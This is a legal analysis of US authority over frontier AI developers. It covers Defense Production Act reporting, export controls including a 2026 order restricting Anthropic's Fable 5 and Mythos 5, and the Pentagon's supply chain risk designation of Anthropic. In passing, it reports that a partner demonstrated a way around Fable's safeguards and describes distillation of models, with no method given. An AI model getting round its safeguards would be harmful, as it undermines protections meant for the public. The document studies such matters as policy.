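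The power to inspect "property" might allow the government to evaluate AI models itself. A model stored on a company's servers is arguably the company's property, so officials might claim a right to examine it. A useful examination would consist of giving the model tasks and looking at its answers. No one seems to have tried this, and a developer would reply that Congress had warehouses and account books in mind. But the argument has some basis in the statute's text, which makes it stronger than the argument for ordering a company to run new tests.

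### Why the Act does not support a licence

Under section 705, the President can forbid only a refusal to provide information. If Company A ignored BIS's questions, a court could order it to answer and its managers might be prosecuted, but training the model would still be legal. BIS could not make developers wait to train until it had declared their answers complete, because that would amount to a licensing requirement.

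Title I goes further, letting the President require a company to accept a defence contract and perform it before its other work. But such an order makes a supplier do something for the government, so a developer with no government order to fill would have nothing to prioritise. Licensing would instead stop a developer from doing something until it gets permission.

Title I also lets the President allocate materials, services and facilities, and an official could use this power to come closer to licensing. In a chip shortage, the President might direct chips to defence contractors and leave an AI developer with too few for a large training run. To control how a material is distributed on the civilian market, he must find that it is "scarce and critical" and essential to national defence, and that the country can't otherwise meet its defence needs without seriously disrupting that market. An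 official could then require approval for any purchase of more than 10,000 chips.

The scheme might be lawful for as long as the shortage lasted if approvals of chip sales depended on defence needs. But if approval required the buyer's model to pass a safety test, a court would very probably treat the scheme as an AI licensing system that Congress had never authorized. The scarcity finding would have nothing to do with that condition, because more chips would not fix a safety problem.

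The Congressional Research Service also describes a bill, H.R. 7688, that would narrow Title I further. Under the bill, the President could prioritise contracts only to address a declared national emergency, a natural disaster or a public health emergency. The House Financial Services Committee approved the bill 41–0 in April 2026, but the Senate had no companion bill as of August.

### The threat against Anthropic

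In February 2026 a dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic briefly made it a practical question what Title I can compel. The Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's model Claude for all lawful purposes, while Anthropic insisted on excluding mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth reportedly threatened to invoke the DPA to make the company comply. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, publicly confirmed the threat and refused to drop the exclusions. The Pentagon then turned to procurement law, so no court had to decide whether the threat was lawful.

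The government would have had a fairly good case if it had wanted only more of the service Anthropic was already selling, or faster delivery of it. Title I covers services as well as materials, and the Pentagon was an existing customer.

The Commerce Department's rules for priority orders let a supplier reject an order for an item it doesn't supply, or one from a buyer who won't meet its regular terms of sale. If the Pentagon had ordered Anthropic to remove its limits on use, Anthropic could have argued that they were among those terms. The Pentagon could have answered that a supplier shouldn't be able to defeat a defence order by putting the disputed limits in its standard contract. It isn't obvious how a court would resolve this. An order to retrain Claude to do things it had been trained to refuse would have been much harder to defend, because the Pentagon would have been demanding a new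 product.

Even a complete victory would have given the Pentagon only better access to one company's model, and no agency would have gained a general power to decide which models developers may train or release. The Institute for Law & AI's 2024 survey of existing authorities includes the Defense Production Act among the statutes that agencies might use, but the Act's powers suit very different purposes.

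### Does 10^26 still find the right models?

The 10^26-operation threshold would have missed many of the next-generation models its drafters wanted it to cover. Anthropic's "Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier" (December 2026) reports that most Claude models released in 2026 used fewer than 10^26 operations, including some that advanced the frontier.

If training methods become three times as efficient in a year, a developer needs only about 3.3 × 10^25 operations to match a model that took 10^26 the year before. BIS could lower the threshold without Congress, because the statute contains no number. But a lower threshold would also cover companies whose models are well behind the frontier.

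The cluster threshold might have saved part of the 2024 proposal. A developer that bought a cluster above 10^20 operations a second would have had to notify BIS regardless of what it trained there. Reaching that threshold takes 100,000 chips that each perform 10^15 operations a second, or fewer if the chips are faster. BIS's follow-up questions would then have covered the developer's dual-use foundation models, which the agency defined by size, breadth and dangerous abilities, with no compute threshold.

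So a model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations could still have been reported. But BIS also wrote that it meant the rule for models that met its technical conditions, and a company could have cited this to avoid reporting smaller ones. Reporting based on possession of a computing cluster also works badly when a developer rents its chips, because the cloud company possesses the cluster and can report its location but may know little about the model.

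A better answer is to drop the threshold, which section 705 does not require. For the January 2024 survey, BIS identified the relevant companies and wrote to them. It could do so again, choosing developers by how well their released models perform and asking about their next models, however much compute those use. This approach might miss an unknown company that trained a powerful model in secret. But there are few frontier developers and most are well known, so surveying them by name would probably find more of the important models today than a 10^26 rule would. It would also be more like the surveys BIS has always done.

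### The Act in December 2026

As of 5 December 2026, the Defense Production Act (DPA) is in force, but most of it expires on 11 December. A one-sentence amendment moved the expiry date from 30 September (Congressional Record, 2026). It was part of a bill that also kept the government funded, which President Trump signed on 2 September (White House, *Congressional Bill H.R. 6500 Signed into Law*, 2026).

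Another short extension of the DPA is likely, though not guaranteed, because the next stopgap funding bill would be a natural place to include it. CBS News' *Congress returns with short timeline to avoid government shutdown* describes such a bill as apparently inevitable, and the White House has suggested one that could run through 31 March. Congress has reauthorised parts of the Act at least 53 times since 1950, but it let the authority lapse as recently as October and November 2025. H.R. 7688 would extend the Act to 30 September 2031 and raise the maximum fine for refusing to provide information from $10,000 to $100,000.

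If the Act lapses, it is unclear whether the information power lapses with it. Section 705 lasts "while this chapter is in effect and for a period of two years thereafter", which seems to keep it alive until late 2028. But according to the U.S. Code, the section is also subject to the Act's general termination clause. The government would argue that the two extra years must have some effect. A developer could answer that the government may collect information only to enforce or administer the Act, and that once the rest has expired, there is little left to administer beyond old contracts and past violations. On that view, BIS could finish an investigation it had already begun but would have trouble justifying a new survey of AI companies.

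## Export controls: from the 2025 rule on model weights to the 2026 order against Anthropic

The Defense Production Act lets officials require an AI developer to answer questions, but not to get permission before training a model. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA), which has no expiry date, lets the Commerce Department require a licence for an export and refuse to grant one.

The department has used this power on AI models twice. In January 2025 it required a licence to send the weights of the largest closed models abroad, but it dropped the rule before companies had to comply. In June 2026 it ordered Anthropic to block foreigners everywhere from using two new models, and Anthropic switched them off for Americans as well. The department withdrew the order after 18 days, and no court decided whether it was lawful.

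### What counts as an export

Commerce applies ECRA through the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which BIS administers. The regulations cover goods, software and technology. ECRA defines "technology" as information needed to develop, produce or use an item, such as the design of a jet engine.

Most American exports need no licence. An exporter checks whether the item is on BIS's control list, whether its entry on the list requires a licence for the destination country, and whether the buyer or intended use is restricted. The check on buyers and uses applies even to items that aren't on the list. An ordinary laptop can usually go to a school in Vietnam without a licence, but sending it to Chinese military intelligence requires one.

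The regulations also apply to an item after it leaves the United States. Sending it from one foreign country to another is a "reexport", and giving it to a new user within the same country is an "in-country transfer".

If a company releases controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States, the regulations treat the release as an export to that person's home country, called a "deemed export". For example, a company that shows controlled chip designs to an engineer from India in its San Jose office is treated as exporting them to India. US citizens and permanent residents don't count as foreign persons.

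### Letters to single companies

BIS usually changes its licensing requirements by publishing a rule. It can also send an is-informed letter, which tells one company that a named transaction now needs a licence. The letter is unpublished and takes effect immediately, so it makes sense when a shipment might leave before BIS could issue a rule, which would take months. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, Commerce has used such letters fairly regularly to control sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese customers, often before it issued a public rule.

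A company that receives such a letter has little procedural protection. Congress exempted BIS's work under ECRA from the Administrative Procedure Act's public comment requirements and judicial review provisions. A company therefore can't use that Act to challenge a letter as arbitrary. It also can't argue that BIS skipped public comment, the argument a California judge accepted in blocking the $100,000 H-1B charge. ECRA itself requires notice only for controls on "emerging and foundational technologies", which the government must first identify through a process that involves several departments and the public.

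The company can still argue that the letter violates the Constitution or goes beyond ECRA, but the second argument is hard to win without the Administrative Procedure Act. In 2022 the D.C. Circuit refused to lift export restrictions on a Chinese textile company because it had not shown that BIS had crossed a clear and mandatory limit in ECRA, a standard that a company may fail to meet even if it has the better reading of the statute.

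### The 2025 rule on model weights

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) published its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, in the last week of the Biden administration. Most of the rule concerned advanced chips, but it also created a new entry on the control list for the weights of closed models (those with unpublished weights) trained with more than 10^26 operations. Exporting those weights would require a licence for every destination, including allied countries.

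BIS explained that it chose weights because developers often publish a model's basic design, or competitors can work it out, while producing the weights takes an expensive training run. Anyone who steals the weights and has enough computing power can run the model without its developer.

The licence requirement covered allies because BIS worried about theft and diversion. The agency pointed to Chinese companies that had bought restricted chips through subsidiaries in countries without controls, and thought that a model could be stolen even from a trustworthy buyer abroad. Officials would have judged each application by the destination, the model's performance and the security measures the recipient agreed to.

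This was a fairly conventional use of ECRA, since a file of weights that crosses a border looks much like other technology exports. BIS also consulted the Defense, Energy and State Departments, published its criteria, invited comments and gave companies four months to prepare.

The rule would not have required a licence to train a model, though. A company could have used 10^27 operations to train one in Texas and kept the weights there without a licence.

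On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, BIS announced that it would rescind the rule and told its staff not to enforce it in the meantime, as Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS to Rescind Rule on Export Controls for AI Chips* reported. The announcement did not repeal the rule, and according to the law firm Pillsbury, the GAO later found that it was still in the Code of Federal Regulations. The GAO also concluded that the instruction not to enforce it was itself a rule of the kind agencies must submit to Congress.

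The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) did not formally rescind the rule until 19 November 2026, in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) confirms that this removed the entry for model weights. So when Commerce acted against Anthropic in June 2026, a control on weights was still in the regulations, but nobody was enforcing it. It might not have covered the new models anyway, because it applied only to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and Anthropic reported in December 2026 that most Claude models released that year had used fewer.

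### The order of 12 June 2026

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which run on the same underlying model. Fable had strong safeguards and was for general use. Mythos had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity.

Anthropic received an is-informed letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick at 5:21 p.m. on Friday, 12 June, ten days after a presidential order on voluntary testing of new models. The letter required the company to apply for an individual licence before any export, reexport or in-country transfer of either model, including deemed exports. *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (News Times, 2026) reports that Lutnick threatened civil and criminal penalties and did not explain why the restrictions were necessary. A wilful violation of ECRA can bring up to 20 years in prison.

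The order covered foreigners inside and outside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone within hours. The R Street Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, explains that people can register for a cloud service with little more than an email address and can easily disguise their location. Britain's AI Security Institute lost access to models it was testing.

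On 18 June two Democrats and two Republicans in the House sent Lutnick a letter, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). They asked him to explain by 26 June what evidence he had, whether he had judged competing models by the same standard, and what Anthropic had to do to get the order lifted.

A customer, Legion LegalTech, sued the government on 23 June. Three days later, Lutnick partly lifted the licence requirement for Mythos. According to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026), he exempted Anthropic's foreign employees and more than 100 American institutions, including their foreign employees, but did not mention Fable.

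Lutnick withdrew the restrictions on both models on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access the next day. *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Baran, 2026) reports that Lutnick relied on a new assessment of the risk and on Anthropic's promises to look for and report security problems and to work with the government on releases of current and future models. He reserved the right to reimpose the licence requirement if Anthropic broke its promises or circumstances changed.

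### Two accounts of the risk

The government said little in public, but Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026) relays an account of its side from David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI. According to Sacks, a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government, reportedly Amazon, had demonstrated a way around Fable's safeguards that he considered serious enough to make a cyber weapon usable. He said the administration asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and turned to export controls as a last resort when Anthropic refused. Lutnick's later letters referred to "diversion risks" (Axios, *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*, 2026). Semafor reports that officials worried Anthropic had given Mythos to partners with close links to China.

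Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) described the bypass as narrow and the software flaws it uncovered as minor and already known. Testers inside and outside government had spent thousands of hours on the safeguards before release without finding a general way around them. After a longer review, Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reported that several less capable models, including a competitor's, could find the same flaws. The company nonetheless trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time. It also wrote that the Commerce Department's testing centre had examined the old and new safeguards and found both extraordinarily strong.

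This disagreement is partly about facts that outsiders can't check and partly about what the government should have to show. *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (Hoefer, 2026) contrasts a test based on how much a model adds to what an adversary can already do with one based only on whether the model has a dangerous capability. Anthropic's comparison with other models is a strong answer under the first test but nearly irrelevant under the second. Hoefer thinks critics underrate the second, stricter test, because nobody can take a capability back once it has spread.

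Lutnick never announced which test he was using. The regulation he relied on, however, requires a particular kind of danger.

### A worldwide ban under a rule about listed countries

The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds for the order. One is section 4817(b)(1) of Title 50, the part of ECRA on emerging and foundational technologies essential to national security. The other is section 744.22 of the export regulations, on military intelligence.

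Section 4817 partly supports the government because it expressly allows interim controls and gives the example of informing a person that a licence is required, so Congress expected BIS to send letters. But the power applies only to technologies that the government has already identified through a process that includes public notice, and the House members asked whether Commerce had followed that process. The letter came only three days after the models' release, so the government would have had to point to an earlier decision that identified the technology in general terms.

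Section 744.22 has a different weakness, which is that it is much narrower than the order. It lets BIS require a licence for specific exports of any item within the regulations, even an unlisted one, when there is an unacceptable risk that the item will reach military intelligence in certain countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela. The order required a licence for every foreigner in the world, including a Canadian using Fable in Toronto to draft contracts, regardless of any link to military intelligence in those countries.

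The government could answer that nobody can know who is behind an online account. A Chinese intelligence officer might use a Canadian's login, and BIS cited the risk of diversion when it required worldwide licences for weights in 2025. That argument has some force, but in 2025 BIS used it to support a general rule, whereas section 744.22 covers only specific exports and named countries. If the mere possibility of diversion were enough, the section's list of countries would not limit its reach.

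Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported abilities gave BIS a factual basis to worry about foreign military intelligence, but calls the worldwide scope "without precedent". An order limited to the listed countries, or to accounts with suspected links to them, would have been much easier to defend. Harvard Law Review points out that Lutnick also didn't explain which military-intelligence uses the models made possible.

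### Whether a model is "technology"

Lutnick's letter applied the licence requirement to the two models themselves. According to Mayer Brown, Commerce had never before treated a model, as opposed to its weights or source code, as controlled technology. Under the statutory definition, technology must be information necessary for developing, producing or using another item, and Lutnick didn't name one in the letter. Fable might help an engineer design an engine, but unlike the blueprint, it isn't necessary for producing the engine.

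The weights are easier to fit into the regulations because a developer can send them abroad as a file. Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, thinks they fit most clearly.

Even so, a developer could argue that giving a foreign employee in California access to model weights isn't an export, although sending the weights to Toronto still is. The deemed-export rule covers technology and source code but not object code, the version of a program that a computer runs and people can't easily read. Weights are also unreadable and useful mainly for running a model, which arguably makes them closer to object code than to technology such as a blueprint. BIS took the opposite view in 2025, when it listed weights as technology, and according to the Harvard Law Review, access to them probably is a release of technology.

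Harvard Law Review also says Anthropic could plausibly have used an exclusion for software already in wide circulation. The exclusion seems a poor fit for Fable, because Anthropic sold access to the model and never distributed copies. It would be far more useful to a developer that had already posted its weights publicly online.

### Whether an answer releases the model

When someone in Toronto sends Fable a question, the prompt goes to a server, which sends back text. The customer never receives the model's weights or source code. If Anthropic runs the model on a server in the United States, only the answer leaves the United States.

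A deemed export occurs only if the company "releases" technology or source code. BIS explained in a 2016 rule that briefly seeing an item isn't necessarily a release, and that potential access isn't one because it doesn't reveal the technology. The Harvard Law Review concludes that treating an exchange with a chatbot as a release of the model is a "considerable stretch".

BIS's earlier advice on cloud services also favours the developers. In opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS advised companies that letting a customer use software remotely is not an export if the customer receives no technology or source code. Those opinions were still on its website in June 2026. Cloud companies have relied on that view for almost twenty years, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026).

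Since *Loper Bright*, a court would decide for itself what ECRA means, and any weight it gave to BIS's long-standing advice would help Anthropic's customers. Commerce has a little more latitude in interpreting its own regulations, because courts sometimes defer to an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous rule. They usually refuse if the new reading would catch people by surprise, as a letter sent late on a Friday afternoon would.

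The best argument for Commerce relies on distillation, in which someone sends a model an enormous number of questions and uses the answers to train a copy. If a customer can recover much of a model this way, selling access seems somewhat like transferring the technology gradually. Anthropic could hardly dismiss the danger, since it has accused foreign laboratories such as DeepSeek of distilling its models.

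But engineers can also recover source code from object code, though slowly and imperfectly, yet the regulations don't treat giving a foreigner object code in the United States as a deemed export. Most customers also aren't distilling anything. Commerce could use the distillation argument to justify limits on very heavy or suspicious use, but it doesn't justify requiring a licence for a Canadian lawyer who asks ten questions about a lease.

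### Weights, outputs and access

Rozenshtein suggests another theory, that an answer could itself be "technology" if it contains the information someone needs to build or use a controlled cyberattack tool. The company clearly releases such an answer to the user, which avoids the problem that the model stays on the server. Harvard Law Review replies that the order named the models and not their answers, and that answers the model hasn't written yet offer only potential access.

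Suppose a Canadian in Toronto asks a model to draft a lease, explain how firewalls work, and write a working attack tool of a kind on BIS's list. If Commerce controls only weights, none of the three requests needs a licence. If it controls outputs, only the attack tool does. A control on access covers all three and any other request the user makes.

| Object of the control | Transaction that needs a licence | People most affected | Main legal problem |
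|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Sending the file abroad or releasing it to foreign staff | Foreign researchers and overseas data centres | Weights may resemble object code, which the deemed-export rule leaves out |
| Outputs | Giving a foreigner information needed for a controlled item | Users who seek dangerous information | Commerce has to identify the items and the kinds of answer |
| Access | Letting a foreigner use the model at all | All foreign users | BIS has long advised that using software remotely isn't an export |

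A control on outputs matches the danger best, but it depends on the developer's filters. If those filters reliably stop dangerous answers, there is little reason to cut off everyone else. Rozenshtein thought Commerce could justify a blanket ban only by showing that Anthropic's filters weren't good enough, which was what the two sides disagreed about.

Rozenshtein's view that the order had a plausible legal basis is closer to the critics' view than it sounds. He wrote on 15 June, before Bloomberg published the letter, and even then found it "far from clear" that using a model remotely is an export. The critics had read the letter and knew that it covered all access and relied on section 744.22. His case for controlling weights, and perhaps some outputs, still holds up, but it doesn't justify the order Lutnick actually sent.

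Commerce also had a narrower option. ECRA lets it restrict some of the help Americans give to foreign weapons programmes and military intelligence services, even when that help involves no export. An order under that power not to serve Chinese military intelligence might have avoided the argument about "release", and it would have affected very few of Fable's users.

### The lawsuit that no court decided

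Legion LegalTech, a San Jose company, built its drafting and case-management software for lawyers on Anthropic's models. Some of its developers are Canadians working from Canada. In a complaint filed in Washington, D.C., it called the harm from the shutdown "existential" and asked the court to vacate the order, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026). MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5* (2026) reports that Legion accused the government of exceeding its authority under both ECRA and the emergency powers statute.

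Legion had probably suffered the kind of injury needed for standing, even though Lutnick had written to Anthropic, not Legion. Anthropic had cut off access only because of the order and wanted to restore it, so a ruling against the government would very likely have led to Legion regaining access.

On an ordinary reading of the law, Legion had the better case. The main obstacle was ECRA's exemption from the Administrative Procedure Act, since a judge might have found Commerce's interpretation wrong without finding that it violated a clear limit. Legion's best arguments would therefore have rested on the list of countries in section 744.22 and the public process in section 4817, both specific limits that the government has to explain away. The meaning of "release" is more open to dispute. A judge would also have hesitated to overrule the government on a current security threat, particularly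 if the major questions doctrine has an exception for foreign affairs.

Legion dropped the suit after Anthropic restored access, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, a notice from Spencer Fane, the law firm that represented Legion. Commerce could send another letter on the same theory, and the next challenger would have to start from the beginning.

### What Congress thought the law lacked

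Five months before the order, the House of Representatives voted 369–22 for the *Remote Access Security Act*, which would give Commerce power over remote access by adding it to ECRA alongside exports, reexports and in-country transfers. The term would cover a foreign person's use of a controlled item over a network from a different location, if the Secretary of Commerce determines that the use could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy.

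The bill's supporters mostly wanted to stop Chinese companies from renting American chips in other countries. In the House debate (*Remote Access Security Act*, Congressional Record, 2026), the sponsor, Representative Lawler, said that existing controls "do not apply to remote access of items". Representative Amo, a Democrat who supported the bill, said more cautiously that the law doesn't "explicitly cover" such access. The bill isn't limited to chips, and it would apparently also cover remote access to a controlled model on a server.

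A vote by one chamber in 2026 can't prove what Congress meant in 2018. The Department of Homeland Security made the same point about failed bills when it defended its weighted visa lottery. Commerce could add that Congress sometimes passes laws to confirm a power an agency already has, and Amo's wording is consistent with that purpose.

BIS itself had pushed for this bill, and WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) infers that BIS believed it needed the change. Together with the cloud opinions, this history still makes it hard for Commerce to argue that ECRA had covered remote use all along.

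The Senate sent the House bill to its Banking Committee, according to The Lobby News' *Remote Access Security Act*. Senators from both parties introduced their own version, but the Senate had passed neither by mid-November 2026, according to ABP Live's *Nvidia Warns Customers Of Legal Trouble Over China's Access To AI Chips*. The bill will lapse if it doesn't pass before this Congress ends in early January 2027.

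If the bill becomes law, Commerce will have a far better answer to the objection that using a model isn't an export. But it will still need a regulation that fits the order it wants to issue, and the list of countries in section 744.22 will be as much of a problem as it was in June.

### Chips in foreign data centres

BIS has since claimed some power over remote access without waiting for the Senate. The rule it published in November 2026 requires a licence to export advanced chips to a foreign data centre if the exporter knows that the centre will supply more than a set amount of computing power to companies headquartered in China or certain other countries. BIS maintains that its rules had covered some of these arrangements since 2023, a claim that surprised many companies, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026).

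Much of this rule has a better legal basis than the order against Anthropic, because it begins with the physical shipment of a chip, and BIS has always been able to ask who will use an export and for what. The legal basis is weaker where the rule requires data centres that already own their chips to get a licence within 90 days if they want to keep serving Chinese customers. BIS argues that switching to a forbidden use counts as an in-country transfer, but it couldn't argue this about a model whose weights have never left the United States. WilmerHale doubts that BIS clearly has the authority for every part of the rule.

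The November rule also creates a limited form of compute reporting. It requires a licence for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, but waives it for companies with American headquarters if the supplier sends BIS detailed monthly reports. The government will learn from these reports how many chips American companies are installing in those countries, but the rule doesn't require reports on clusters in the United States.

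### Why domestic use is out of reach

Commerce can require a licence to send model weights abroad, and it could probably make passing a safety test a condition of the licence. Under the 2025 rule, it would have considered the recipient's security in a similar way. Commerce can also control chips and, if it writes the regulation properly, some dangerous outputs. Each of these powers applies only when something crosses a border or when a foreign person or a foreign military or weapons programme is involved.

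Suppose a company with only American employees trains a model in Ohio and sells access only to Americans whose identity it has checked. The company exports nothing, so Commerce would have no transaction to license under ECRA, even if the model were more dangerous than Fable. The Remote Access Security Act wouldn't change this, because it also concerns access by foreigners.

Few frontier developers look like that company, because many of their researchers are foreign. If Commerce controlled weights again, a laboratory might need licences before those people could do their jobs. Officials could slow a domestic training run by refusing the licences, even without the power to license the training itself. Rozenshtein warns that this might keep out some of the people a company needs to fix a security problem, and that over time it would make foreign talent hard to recruit.

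The June order affected Americans in a similar way. It allowed them to keep using Fable, but they lost access only because Anthropic couldn't separate them from other users. A developer that verifies its users' nationality could keep its American customers during the next order, which would give the government less leverage over it.

That leverage was considerable in June. During the talks, Anthropic agreed to give officials earlier access to its most capable new models and their safeguards, and to tell them about serious bypasses. It said some of these promises continued testing it had done with the government for nearly two years. ECRA doesn't let Commerce demand such tests before an American company sells a model to Americans.

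## Procurement law: the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk

When the government is the customer, it can require a safety test in the contract, and a developer that objects can turn down the sale.

In February 2026, after Anthropic refused a contract term, the Trump administration tried to cut it off from every federal agency and every company that does business with the military. A California court struck down most of these measures in August, but in September the D.C. Circuit upheld a narrower exclusion from the Pentagon's own systems and contracts.

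### What the Pentagon already required

The government has broad freedom to choose its suppliers, as the Supreme Court recognised in *Perkins v. Lukens Steel Co.* (1940), and it can use that freedom to examine a product closely. When Anthropic sought to sell Claude to the Pentagon, officials vetted the company for 18 months before granting it a Top Secret facility clearance, and they separately approved Claude under the government's security programme for cloud services, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

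The Pentagon and outside cloud companies also test each new Claude model before the military uses it. They give it prompts that imitate real tasks and compare its behaviour with baseline results and human answers. Anthropic doesn't run or supervise these tests.

This is a compulsory model evaluation, and the Pentagon won't deploy a model it hasn't approved. The Pentagon doesn't need a licensing statute to require it, because a developer that fails can still sell the model to everyone else.

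An agency can also use its contracts to remove safeguards. On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told his department to put an "any lawful use" clause in every contract for AI services.

### The two exclusion statutes

If the Pentagon stops buying from a supplier, it can still receive that supplier's products as part of other contractors' work. Two statutes let officials prevent this.

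The older one, section 3252 of Title 10, dates from 2010 and protects the Pentagon's national security systems, such as those used for intelligence or for commanding troops. Under its definition, a supply chain risk exists when an "adversary" might sabotage such a system, "maliciously introduce unwanted function" or subvert it in some other way, in order to spy on it or make it work less well. Before excluding a supplier, the Secretary must:

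- consult procurement or other relevant officials
- determine in writing that the exclusion is necessary to protect national security and that less intrusive measures aren't reasonably available
- notify committees of Congress, explaining which less intrusive measures he considered and why they wouldn't work

The Pentagon's own regulations add a risk assessment by its Under Secretary for Intelligence.

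Civilian agencies can also use Section 4713 of Title 41, part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* (2026) quotes the section's definition of supply chain risk, which covers "any person" who might sabotage information technology or "maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise manipulate" it. The section also requires findings about necessity and less intrusive measures. An agency must normally follow set procedures before an exclusion takes effect, but it can shorten them for an urgent national security interest.

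The excluded company has 60 days to ask the D.C. Circuit for review (Hickey, 2026, *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Determination*). According to Mayer Brown (2026), federal contractors must check a government website for new exclusion orders at least every three months, and the same clause binds their subcontractors.

### From a contract dispute to a blacklist

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon and Anthropic discussed adding Claude to a new military platform called GenAI.mil. The Pentagon wanted Anthropic to drop all its usage limits. Anthropic dropped most but kept its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. It argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that existing surveillance law hadn't anticipated what AI can do. On 24 February Hegseth gave the company until 5 p.m. on the 27th to agree.

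At 3:47 p.m. that day, before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving agencies such as the Pentagon up to six months to phase it out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth directed his department to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk. He also announced that no contractor, supplier or partner of the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with the company.

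Hegseth made formal determinations under both statutes on 3 March. These were much narrower than his February announcement. Suppose an aircraft maker uses Claude to write software for a fighter jet and to schedule maintenance on airliners. The formal determinations affected only the work on the jet. The announcement required the company to give up both uses and barred it from renting Anthropic an office.

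Anthropic sued on 9 March. It challenged the section 4713 exclusion in the D.C. Circuit and everything else in a federal trial court in San Francisco.

### Why the California court ruled for Anthropic

Judge Rita Lin blocked the measures before her on 26 March while the case continued, but left the Pentagon free to switch to another AI supplier. On 27 August she ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims.

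The ban on all commercial activity was the easiest to strike down, because the government conceded that no statute authorised it. The government's lawyers argued that Hegseth couldn't have meant what he wrote. Lin replied that Hegseth had announced a final decision in plain words, and that the Pentagon could enforce it quietly by giving no more work to companies that disobeyed.

She then held that Anthropic didn't meet the definition in section 3252. Congress was worried about adversaries who secretly tamper with a system, whereas Anthropic had openly insisted on contract terms. Lin reasoned that the statute's limits would mean nothing if the Pentagon could exclude any supplier it found too difficult to trust.

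The Pentagon had also skipped required steps. Hegseth stated that less intrusive measures weren't available, but the record contained no evidence that anyone had considered them. He also didn't discuss them in his six identical letters to Congress. The risk assessment came from Emil Michael, the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering, who was then negotiating the contract with Anthropic. Michael said his office had taken over such assessments for AI, but the regulation still assigned them to the intelligence under secretary. Lin refused to treat these errors as harmless because Hegseth might have changed his mind with better information.

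She also found that the designation was arbitrary and that the stated reasons appeared to be a pretext. Michael wrote his four-page assessment one business day after Hegseth announced the result. On 4 March, the day after the designation, he emailed Anthropic that the two sides were "very close" to a deal. The government also changed its account of the danger. It first warned that Anthropic might shut Claude off during an operation. When Anthropic showed that it can't access a model once the Pentagon has deployed it, the government argued instead that the company might tamper with a future version.

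Two of Lin's holdings rest on the Constitution. Under the First Amendment, she found that officials had retaliated against Anthropic for criticising them in public. Hegseth had accused the company of "arrogance", and Michael, in his assessment, had partly blamed the increased risk on Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press". The government replied that it would have done the same if Anthropic had refused the term without criticising officials publicly. Lin didn't believe this, because the Pentagon had accepted similar limits for two years without recording any supply chain concern.

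Under the Fifth Amendment, Anthropic was entitled to notice and a chance to respond before officials damaged its reputation and took away its right to compete for federal work. Lin thought a hearing would have mattered, because Anthropic could easily have corrected the mistake about its access to deployed models.

Lin also ruled that nine agencies, including the Pentagon, had acted without legal authority when they stopped using Claude on the President's or Hegseth's orders. Five other agencies won because they had taken only interim steps. Anthropic lost its separate claim that the President's order violated the separation of powers, because it hadn't shown that he clearly lacked authority to issue the order. Lin decided that Anthropic should get a permanent injunction and that the designation should be set aside. Agencies could still end their contracts with Anthropic by lawful means.

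### The Pentagon's case

None of this required the Pentagon to keep using Claude. An officer who relies on a model in combat needs to know it will do what he asks, and ordinary testing may miss a refusal that happens only in an unusual situation. In July, government lawyers told Lin that models are too large and opaque for the military to evaluate like hardware (Huamani 2026, *Judge: Pentagon punished Anthropic for ‘arrogance’*). An early analysis in Lawfare found serious legal problems with the designation but accepted that, from the government's perspective, Claude raised real questions about supplier reliability.

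The Pentagon also had specific complaints. Michael testified that in December 2025 Anthropic's leaders had told officials to call the company in real time if they needed an exception to one of its limits. He also said that an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation. Amodei later assured the Pentagon that the company did not object to that use, but a commander could reasonably want to avoid such a conversation during a war.

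Congress and the President decide what the military may lawfully do, and Hegseth argued that a company shouldn't have a veto over those decisions. Anthropic replied that it left military decisions to the Pentagon and would help it move to another supplier. That is a good answer for direct purchases but a weaker one for subcontracts, because the Pentagon can refuse to buy Claude and still receive work that depends on it.

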